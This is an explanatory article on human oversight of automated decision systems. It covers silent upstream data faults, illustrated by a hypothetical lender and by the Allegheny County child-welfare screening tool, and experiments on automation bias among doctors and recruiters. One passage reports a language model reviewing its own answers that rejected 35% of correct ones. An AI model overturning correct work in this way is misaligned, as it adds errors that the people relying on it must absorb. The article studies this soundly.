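# Human oversight of automated pipelines and the detection of changes in their input data

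## How a change in the data reaches a model's decisions

Human oversight of an automated decision system means that people monitor a computer model's outputs and step in when it goes wrong. Lenders, hospitals and welfare offices use models that take facts about a case and return a number or a verdict, which either takes effect automatically or goes to a staff member first. The facts reach the model through a pipeline, a chain of automatic steps that carries data from its sources through the model to a decision. Other teams or companies often own some of those steps. A change anywhere in the chain before the model is called an upstream change.

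Staff who oversee a pipeline have two jobs that are easy to confuse. One is human validation, which means checking a single output and rejecting it if it is wrong. The other is noticing that a data source has changed, which is a separate task because the evidence may not show in any one case.

### One loan application

A hypothetical lender buys income data from a payroll company, which sends a file (the source) every month. A nightly job at the lender matches each record to an application, converts the income to thousands and writes it into a table. For each application, the model reads the income from the table as an input, or feature, and estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. A loan officer then sees the application, the income and the model's estimate, and can overrule the recommendation before the lender writes to the applicant.

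The model has one input and a short formula:

log-odds of repayment = −3 + 0.8 × monthly income in thousands

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of repayment to the chance of default, and a log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L). The lender approves anyone at 0.30 or above. A real lender would require better odds and use more than one input, but these simplifications keep the arithmetic short.

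An applicant earns 3.0 thousand a month before tax. Her log-odds are −3 + 2.4 = −0.6, which gives a probability of 0.35, and the lender approves her. Then the payroll company switches the income field from gross to net pay. Her job and pay haven't changed, but the field now contains her take-home pay of 2.2 thousand. Her log-odds become −3 + 1.76 = −1.24, the probability falls to 0.22, and the recommendation changes to refusal. Every step has run as designed, and no program has raised an error.

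The approval line of 0.30 corresponds to an income of about 2.69 thousand. If everyone takes home the same share of their pay as she does, an applicant now needs a gross income of about 3.67 thousand for approval. As long as the field holds net pay, the lender will turn away everyone whose gross income is between those two amounts.

### Three changes that can look alike

The payroll case shows the first kind of problem a model can have after launch, in which someone breaks or redefines a data source while the applicants' real incomes stay the same. The average of the income column could also fall because the population changes. If the lender opens a branch in a university town, many new applicants may really earn 2.2 thousand, and the model's 0.22 is then a fair estimate. The link between income and repayment can change too. If rents rise steeply, people who earn 3.0 thousand may repay 25%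 of the time instead of 35%. The income column looks the same as it did last year, and the model keeps approving people it should refuse.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives these changes a notation in which X is the true facts about a person, Y is the outcome and X* is the value that the pipeline records. A population change alters P(X), the mix of people. A changed link alters P(Y|X), the chance of the outcome given the facts. A broken or redefined source alters P(X*|X), how true facts are recorded. Older lists, such as the one that *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) takes from research on data streams, include changes in how common the outcome is but not recording faults. This omission matters because anyone who looks only at recorded values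 can mistake a recording fault for either of the other changes. After the payroll switch, recorded incomes fall, as they would if applicants were poorer. People with a recorded income of 2.2 thousand would also repay 35% of the time if they got loans, up from 22%, as if the link between income and repayment had changed.

Leest and colleagues tested what happens when a change in the population is confused with a change in how the data are recorded. They trained a model to predict which subscribers would leave a music streaming service, then lowered the recorded listening activity in two ways. In one version, they sampled more users who really listened less. In the other, they set activity to zero for a random half of the users, to imitate an error in matching records between two tables (a failed join). They then used two standard methods to estimate the model's current quality without looking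 at who had left. Importance weighting treats the shift as a population change, and optimal transport treats it as a change in recording. They measured quality by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many leavers the model finds with how many of its warnings are right.

| What really changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
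|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption about the cause was true, but when the assumption was false, its estimate was worse than if the analysts had assumed no change. The remedy also depends on the cause, since a population change may require retraining the model, while a data fault requires repairing the table. A lender who responded to the payroll switch by retraining would fit the model to a mixture of gross and net incomes.

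Some shifts in the data need no remedy. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a sudden drop in page visits by younger users of a shop. The cause could be a campaign aimed at older shoppers, a rival's flash sale, or an unannounced change in the format of the logs. An engineer who has only the statistics for that one column of data cannot tell which it was.

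The size of a disturbance also does not show how much harm it does. In a further simulation with the streaming data, Leest and colleagues introduced five faults over twelve weeks. In week 6, a failed join affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, the most harmful fault by far was a change of monetary units, which is similar to the switch from gross to net.

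### Why no error appears

A program stops when it cannot process its input. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (2025) gives an example using data from an eye tracker. If the supplier renames the gaze-position columns, the change is structural and the pipeline breaks, so somebody finds out within the day. If the columns keep their names but their values shift, the change is semantic and the data continue through the pipeline. A net income of 2.2, for example, is a number in the right column and within the normal range, but the software has no record that the column used to mean something else.

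The result is a silent failure, with wrong outputs but no error message or crash. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports many such failures from seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. One team found only after some months that its own filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another noticed that its model was handling far fewer cases than usual and traced this to an input that had been arriving empty from upstream. In both cases the trouble showed up far from its cause. According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), symptoms tend to appear several steps downstream.

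*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gave an early explanation of why these faults are hard to trace. It compared a program's dependence on other code with a model's dependence on data. Compilers and linkers (the tools that turn source code into a running program) can list code dependencies, and a missing piece stops the build. There was seldom a comparable tool for listing the data a model relied on, so long chains of data dependencies developed that nobody had mapped.

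Three of their observations explain the payroll case. First, the team that owns an input is often separate from the team that owns the model, so an update may come at any time. Second, the supplier may not know who is reading the data, and so cannot warn them of a change. Sculley and colleagues call such readers undeclared consumers. Third, an improvement to an input can do as much damage as a mistake. If an input has been slightly wrong for years, the model has adapted to the error, and quietly correcting it can make the model's decisions worse. Net pay may well be the better measure of what a borrower can afford, but this lender's formula was fitted to gross pay.

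They also describe a company that moves to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the model as an extra input. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which seems like harmless tidying, but the model still relies on them for some products.

Tools have improved since. Two of the seven focus groups had diagrams showing which table feeds which, drawn automatically by the software that schedules their data jobs. The other five had no systematic overview of their own systems in 2025. A practitioner in one of those five spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in the intake of source data.

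### Outcomes that come late or never

The surest way to learn that a model has gone wrong is to compare its outputs with what happened afterwards. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that this outcome data takes 12 to 36 months to arrive for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for card fraud. In the meantime, a lender can monitor only the inputs and the scores. Solozobov tested four such monitors on 1.37 million loans from the American online lender LendingClub. When he altered only the link between inputs and repayment, none of the four readings changed, because none of the monitors used repayment data. Any check that works without outcomes has the same limit. Redefining a data source usually does change the inputs, so statistical measures of input drift may detect it.

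A lender cannot learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it also affects bail, where a judge who detains someone will not find out how that person would have behaved if released. The missing outcomes can far outnumber the known ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications in LendingClub's files for 2012, of which 53,367 led to a loan with a known outcome and 337,277 were rejected. None of the 180,903 applicants with a credit score below 660 received a loan.

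Those files also contain a field with two meanings. For a rejected application, the amount is what the person asked for. For an issued loan, it can be smaller, because LendingClub's credit department sometimes reduced the request. Such problems can go unnoticed for a long time. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, 4,000 of them accepted and 169 of those in default, which researchers had already analysed in print in 2013. It reports two errors in the original data preparation, one in how age was recoded and the other in a duration field whose categories differed between the accepted and rejected files. Neither error changed the study's conclusions.

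The payroll switch falls into this gap. All of its errors are refusals, and the lender never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid. The people the lender still accepts have higher true incomes than before, so defaults fall and the loan book looks healthier. The one trace would appear in a comparison of predicted with actual repayment, which Sculley and colleagues recommend as a routine check. Someone with a gross income of 4.0 thousand gets a score of 0.34 from the net figure, while people like her repay 55% of the time. But this difference would show up only a year or more later, and it would look like good news because borrowers were repaying more often than predicted. If the payroll company had instead switched from net to gross, the lender would have made bad loans and found out through defaults.

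Even then, the KS statistic, a common measure in credit validation, would miss the switch. It measures how well a score separates people who repay from people who default, and it depends only on the order in which the model ranks them. Net pay ranks people in nearly the same order as gross pay, so KS would hardly change. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) recommends that when KS falls, a validator test whether a different mix of applicants explains the drop, then whether a shifted population does, and attribute the rest to the model. A fault in the data source that scrambled the ranking could well be attributed to the model too, and the lender would then replace a sound model.

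Two of the seven focus groups let a small share of cases through without acting on the model's prediction, to observe outcomes that would otherwise be missing. Two others said regulation or business risk ruled this out.

### What review removes

With outcomes so late, lenders lean on the loan officer. How much she removes depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects), and f the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. The share of errors left after review is then

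e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors she adds. With e = 4%, c = 60% and f = 1%, she misses errors in 1.6% of all cases and adds them in 0.96%, so 2.56% of cases are still wrong. She catches 60% of the errors but reduces the total by only about a third. If she wrongly overturns 2.5% of the right outputs, she adds errors in 2.4% of cases, which brings the total back to 4% and cancels the benefit of review. In general, the benefit disappears when f reaches ec/(1 − e). Even a small f adds many errors, because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones in any decent model.

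Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, in which an observer has both a hit rate and a false alarm rate. They call oversight effective if it reliably reduces risk, so a hit rate alone is weak evidence of effectiveness. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a case in which the reviewer was a language model rather than a person. The model reviewed its own answers and found more errors than any other reviewer in the experiment, but accuracy did not improve significantly because it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. In 15 of these 18 rejections, the answering step returned the same correct answer anyway, and in the other three it returned a wrong one. If it had returned a wrong answer all 18 times, accuracy would have fallen below the level without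 review. The false alarm rate f should therefore measure how often a correct output ends up overturned, since objections that nobody acts on do no harm.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states that reviewing a case is worthwhile only if it costs less than the loss from an error multiplied by the fall in the error rate. In the example, the rate falls by 1.44 percentage points, so if a wrong decision costs 1,000, a review is worth at most 14.40.

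All of this assumes that e and c are fixed, but an upstream change can alter both. Suppose that the payroll switch adds wrong refusals in 10% of cases on top of the usual 4% of errors. The officer sees an income of 2.2 and a score of 0.22 in the file, and the two are consistent. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, lists the overseer's ability to detect the relevant cues as one precondition of successful monitoring, and this file contains none. If she catches none of the new errors and performs as before on the rest, 1.6% + 10% + 0.86% = 12.5% of decisions are wrong after review. Her overall catch rate drops from 60% to 17%, even though she reviews files the same way as before.

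If applicants bring payslips, an officer who compares the payslip with the screen may also catch 60% of the new errors, leaving an error rate of about 6.5%. That is still well above the 4% that the model alone produced before the switch, and overturning a refusal corrects only that decision, since later files still contain net pay. She may not make this comparison because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong.

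## A child-welfare hotline where staff corrected faulty risk scores

The loan officer in the payroll example could catch the new errors only if applicants brought payslips for her to compare with the screen. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a better second source because they could open the original records. From 2016 until early 2019, a fault in the data feeding their risk model gave some families the wrong score. The staff went against many of the wrong scores without knowing about the fault.

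### The score and the flag

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate allegations of abuse. Most other reports concern neglect or similar risks, and the county may either investigate or dismiss these (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2024). The hotline's call screeners and their supervisors decide which to do. Until 2016 they looked up each family's records by hand, with uneven results. The county wrote on an earlier version of its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that staff had been dismissing 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

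The county launched the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Its developers describe it in the methodology report *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). The first version combined two models, which used child-welfare, jail, probation, public-benefit and behavioural-health records about the people named in a report. One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home and placed in foster care or elsewhere within two years. The other estimated the chance that, if staff dismissed the report, someone would report the child again within two years. Each estimate was converted to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If two siblings scored 12 and 7 on the removal model and 15 and 11 on the other, the screen showed 15.

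When any child's removal score reached 18, the tool also attached a "mandatory" flag, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report. Despite the label, investigation was only the default for flagged reports and staff had no obligation to follow it, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), a study by Stanford researchers for the county.

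### Histories that came back as zero

The developers had fitted the models to records from 2010 to 2014. In live use, the software queried the county's databases for each call, and some of these queries wrongly returned 0 for counts and yes-or-no indicators. For example, the model could receive a count of 0 for a father with three earlier referrals. Like the payroll switch, this was a recording fault, and it raised no error because 0 is the correct value for the many families with no history.

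The score was usually too low when part of a family's history was missing. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the scores shown between December 2016 and July 2018 with the scores that correct inputs would have given. Depending on the group of staff, the shown scores averaged 13.1 to 13.5 and the recalculated scores 14.2 to 14.6. A gap of about one point on a 20-point scale is easy to overlook. The gap may also have existed since the launch, which would mean there was never a normal period to compare it with. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, add that the score was off by more than five points in only 10% of cases.

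### What the screeners did with wrong scores

Deliberately giving staff wrong scores about real children would be unethical, but here it had happened by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the accident to test whether people override a model when it is wrong. The study covered calls up to December 2017 and excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 27,575 referral records (one for each child in a report) from 11,802 referrals. The researchers could then compare the score staff had seen on the screen with the score recalculated later.

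The staff took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because staffing limits the number of investigations, but they chose different reports. Among reports that deserved a flag by the recalculated score, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The main comparison is between reports with the same shown score. If screeners had simply followed the score, they would have investigated these reports equally often, whether or not the score was right. Instead, among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Reports that should have been flagged led to an investigation at roughly the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low.

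Later decisions suggest that the extra visits were worthwhile. After visiting a family, the investigating social worker decides whether to accept it for service, which means opening a case and offering help. In the same 11-to-15 band, investigators accepted more than half of the families with understated scores and 15% of the rest. The score cannot have swayed these decisions directly, because the investigator is a different person from the screener and, according to Fortune (2023), isn't allowed to know the score. There is no comparable evidence on the roughly 40% of understated reports in that band that staff chose not to investigate.

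The results for flagged reports are weaker. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of wrongly flagged ones, which looks like a modest correction. But Fogliato and colleagues count only 41 wrong flags in a slightly smaller set of reports, and a rate of 57% measured on 41 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. After they adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, a wrong flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, although the estimate fell short of their threshold for significance. Those investigations also led to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues interpret these results as a slight tendency towards automation bias where an override needed a supervisor.

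### A second route to the records

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to information was a key reason for the corrections. Screeners hear the call themselves and can open the records of the people named in the report in a program called ClientView. ClientView and the scoring software retrieved the same county data separately, and the zeros appeared only in the data that reached the model. A screener who looked up the father in the example would have found his three referrals. Screeners also have some time to look, since a call and its write-up take 25 to 35 minutes on average. The score appears only after the screener has entered the details of the report, and by then she has usually heard the whole story.

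A reviewer can correct a model's output when her own evidence does not pass through the step that failed. If the county's central database had lost the father's referrals, they would have been missing from both ClientView and the model's input, and the screener would have had only the phone call to rely on.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the screeners had learned to make these decisions without a score and knew how to read raw records. They wondered whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question in 76 screeners, of whom 11 had worked steadily both before and after the launch, 16 had joined later and 49 were temporary. The experienced group investigated more reports at every shown score, but the study found no evidence that experience affected how well staff compensated for wrong scores. Because the groups were so small,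 this result gives reason to doubt that earlier training explains the corrections, but it isn't enough to reject that explanation.

The design of the screen may also have mattered, because it showed a score without the inputs behind it. A line reading "earlier referrals: 0" might have exposed the fault to the first screener who had the file open. It might also have persuaded staff that they no longer needed to open the file, which would have led them to wrongly dismiss more families. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise both possibilities, but the Allegheny data can't show which would have happened because staff never had such a screen.

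### How much the staff really corrected

Staff mostly corrected scores that were too low. Among reports with similar displayed scores, they investigated those with overstated scores about as often as correctly scored ones, as they would have by following the displayed score, except in the highest score band, where they investigated overstated reports less often. In the formula for errors left after review, the catch rate was therefore much higher for understated scores than for overstated ones. An uncorrected overstatement can lead to an investigation that a family might have been spared. Fogliato and colleagues view these cases more favorably, because investigators accepted the families for service at least as often as comparable families with correct scores.

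The fault altered the scores only of families with a history, because a query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family without one. Fogliato and colleagues compared reports with the same recalculated score and found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low as when it had been correct. Perfect correction would only have made the odds equal. The families with understated scores must therefore have differed in some way that the recalculated score misses. They were probably at higher risk, since their odds of acceptance for service were about 2.8 times as high. Some of the gap between 60% and 30% may therefore come from what callers told the screeners, who would have reacted to it with or without a score. The gap is good evidence that staff did not follow the scores blindly, but weaker evidence that they recognised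 when a score was wrong.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and attended to very high and very low ones. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, the result for scores of 11 to 15 reflects decisions they made without using the score.

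The recalculated score is also a poor measure of a child's actual risk, because the model is often wrong even with the right inputs. The developers estimate that in the second version, a child who is later removed from home scores higher than a child who is not removed about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They dropped the model that predicted repeat reports partly because a custody dispute with frequent calls could produce a high score. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) shows how unstable such measures are. In a first analysis, decisions by the tool alone were 4.5% more accurate than those of staff using the tool. In a second analysis on different data, they were 2% less accurate, and the researchers no longer drew a clear conclusion about which was better.

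### Two years of corrections and no diagnosis

Any corrections the screeners made applied to one report at a time, and the next call went through the same queries. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, the screeners were unaware of the problem, and the inputs stayed wrong until February 2019. Fogliato and colleagues write that the county discovered the fault some time after the launch, but how its staff found it remains unclear. The county confirmed to the Associated Press, for *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), that some scores had been wrong for more than two years. During that period, in August 2018, the county updated its public *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), which has an entry on safeguards for making sure the tool is working appropriately.

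Overrides were too common to serve as a warning. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Associated Press that staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, so a few more disagreements would not have stood out. Staff may also have had a ready explanation for each one. The caseworkers Eiermann and colleagues studied attributed mismatches to the algorithm's reliance on past records and lack of context. A screener who expects those weaknesses has little reason to report a strange score as a malfunction. In Allegheny, however, the problem was that too little past data was reaching the model.

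De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the values that the live queries had returned for each input with values recalculated later, and the mismatches were clear. This simple comparison would have exposed the zeros. It requires no outcome data or judgement about any family, but someone must keep the live values. Although the county had kept them, Fogliato and colleagues report that neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault afterwards.

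Because the fault was discovered late, the first evaluation, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, measured the faulty tool together with whatever staff did to make up for the fault. They studied reports from December 2016 to May 2018 and found that investigations more often led to further action or a repeat report, and that staff may have become slightly worse at choosing which reports to dismiss. Scores that are too low would tend to cause the second effect, but the study's design cannot show how much of it came from the fault.

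### The tool after the repair

The developers date the second version of the tool to the end of 2018, so if both dates are right, the fault outlasted the first version by about three months. Their report also describes more ordinary upstream changes. Public-benefit records no longer matched the data used to build the first version. The definitions of behavioural-health diagnoses had also changed, and nobody had the information needed to translate the old categories into the new ones. The developers removed the benefit records and most of the diagnosis inputs. A screener with ClientView could do little about changes like these, since each family's file would look normal.

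The second Stanford evaluation covers October 2019 to March 2021, after the repair. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), reports that the chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points compared with the period before the tool. Staff investigated low-risk children less often and high-risk children substantially more often, and fewer investigated children left home within six months. County policy also changed in other ways over the same years, so these results cannot all be attributed to the tool. The summary does not mention the fault.

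Studies disagree about the tool's effect on racial disparity, perhaps partly because they cover different periods. Fogliato and colleagues, using data from the fault period, found a 9-point gap between the shares of reports investigated for Black children and for other children, both before and after the launch. The tool alone would have widened the gap to 15 points, so the staff's independent judgment kept it down. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. Cheng and Chouldechova found that reports about white children were more likely to carry overstated scores, which distorts any racial comparison of reports with the same displayed score from those years.

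Overriding the tool takes more effort under the second version, because a supervisor must justify in writing any decision to dismiss a report in the high-risk group, which made up 24% of reports in 2019. Reading these reasons together could help an analyst spot a pattern that is hard to see in separate overrides. On its current web page, the county says the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it.

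The county also added a default for low scores. When the highest score in a report is below 11 and every child is at least 12 years old, the screen recommends dismissal. This covered only 4% of reports in 2019, but the American Civil Liberties Union, in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, describes a broader low-risk label for reports that score below 11 and involve no child under 7. Missing histories lower scores, so if the queries returned zeros again, some families who need a visit would fall into that group, and the screener would have to override a recommendation as well as a low score.

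## Experiments in which reviewers are shown wrong AI suggestions

The Allegheny screeners went against many wrong scores, but because the faulty scores arose by accident, it is hard to say how much of the correction came from recognising errors. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by planting wrong suggestions among right ones, so they know the correct answer to every case and can count how often reviewers reach it. Most recent studies are of doctors, and most of these have found that a wrong suggestion lowers their accuracy, sometimes drastically.

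### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when a loan officer refuses an applicant because of a score of 0.22 despite having a payslip for 3.0 thousand on her desk. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, an upstream change might empty one of a fraud detector's inputs so that it stops flagging anything, and an officer might then accept a forged payslip because no warning appeared. Upstream faults can cause either kind of error, but researchers have mostly planted wrong suggestions, so they know much more about errors of commission.

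Human-factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it came from a machine. In the formula for errors left after review, automation bias lowers the catch rate c, and algorithm aversion raises f, the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Five radiology societies discuss both tendencies in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, and question the assumption that a human reader and an AI tool will correct each other's mistakes.

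### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

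| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images right. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to be swayed by suggestions of a category that was too high.

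Every image came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 images unaided. If the images were hard, the AI did not cause all of the drop, but difficulty alone seems unlikely to explain a fall of 60 points.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only 30 readings per group these figures are rough, but they suggest that enough experience can sometimes protect a reader completely from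 false AI markings.

### Doctors with faulty chatbot advice

The most direct test of trained reviewers is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. The advice was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

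Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three, and the gap was larger among the doctors who read the advice. The doctors were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

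Studies of health professionals disagree about whether wrong AI suggestions reduce their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes an experiment in which doctors' accuracy held steady when an AI gave them a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Laypeople in the same experiment gained about 13% in accuracy from explanations when the AI was right and lost about 21% when it was wrong. By contrast, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy well below its level without AI. The same review suggests that such differences arise partly because people defer more to an output when it is harder to check independently. That fits Allegheny, where screeners could check the records themselves.

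In all of these experiments, the case material was sound and only the suggestion was wrong. A careful reader could find the error by looking at the mammogram, for example. After the payroll switch, the file itself is wrong, so the catch rates above probably overstate how often reviewers would catch faults in the data source.

### Showing people how the model works

A common proposal is to let reviewers see inside the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four online experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction, but only some saw the model's formula.

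The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula made estimates closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people who had one. On ordinary apartments the model helped, and participants would have done even better by copying its predictions. A second experiment with lower prices had similar results.

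In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula did no harm. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that earlier numbers on the screen had influenced their final estimates. In the fourth experiment, they removed the earlier numbers and showed some participants a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the message gave estimates further from the bad prediction, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

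The message worked because somebody knew which apartments were odd, like one with three bathrooms and one bedroom. A similar warning would catch some data faults, such as a price in the wrong currency, but not the payroll switch, because a monthly income of 2.2 thousand doesn't look strange in a single case. The experiments also don't show whether Allegheny should have put the model's inputs on the screen, because every participant could see the inputs.

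### Why a more reliable model can have a worse reviewer

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in artificial baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. This is called the low-prevalence effect, or the rarity effect. Untrained observers may miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that the effect also occurs in radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers looking out for hazards.

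Part of the cause is habit, since people who almost always answer "nothing there" come to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have finished looking. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in breast cancer screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so "nothing there" is nearly always right.

A reviewer of an accurate model also looks for rare targets, which are the model's wrong outputs. This comparison is an inference, because the experiments used images, not case files. If it holds, the catch rate c in the formula falls as the model's error rate e falls.

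Besides habit, a reviewer has a rational reason to look less closely. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who uses a machine's signal about a candidate to work out the probability that the candidate is good. She can follow the machine, or she can study the file, which takes effort C and always gives the right answer. Studying the file is worth the effort only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range the risk of error from following the machine is smaller than C.

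Suppose that half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1. Under Dell'Acqua's formula for the signal, a machine that is right 75% of the time leaves the recruiter unsure about 80% of candidates. She studies those files, follows the machine on the rest, and misjudges 1.0% of all candidates. A machine that is right 87.5% of the time leaves her unsure about only 41%, so she studies fewer files and misjudges 1.6%. Beyond some level of accuracy, a better machine reduces her errors again, and a perfect one would need no checking.

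Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew the candidates' real scores. Some recruiters had an algorithm that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75%, and all knew how accurate theirs was. Those with the better algorithm made less accurate decisions. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically.

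Experienced recruiters accounted for the difference because they made the effort to improve on the weaker algorithm's advice. The radiology studies found that experience protects people from bad advice, and this result suggests that the protection depends on whether they use that experience. The mathematical model also implies that algorithm aversion improves decisions, but only because it assumes that a careful reviewer is never wrong, whereas real reviewers sometimes overturn correct answers.

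Both the habit and the motive imply that a reliable model makes its reviewer worse at catching errors when its inputs fail. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors when they are common and 40% when they are rare. Her model is wrong 1% of the time, until an upstream fault raises this to 14%. If she keeps missing 40% of errors, 5.6% of all cases will be wrong after review, compared with 1.4% if she missed 10%. Her performance could recover, but only if she finds out that errors have become common. At a lender, she would wait a year or more for the outcome data that would show this.

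### What researchers have tried

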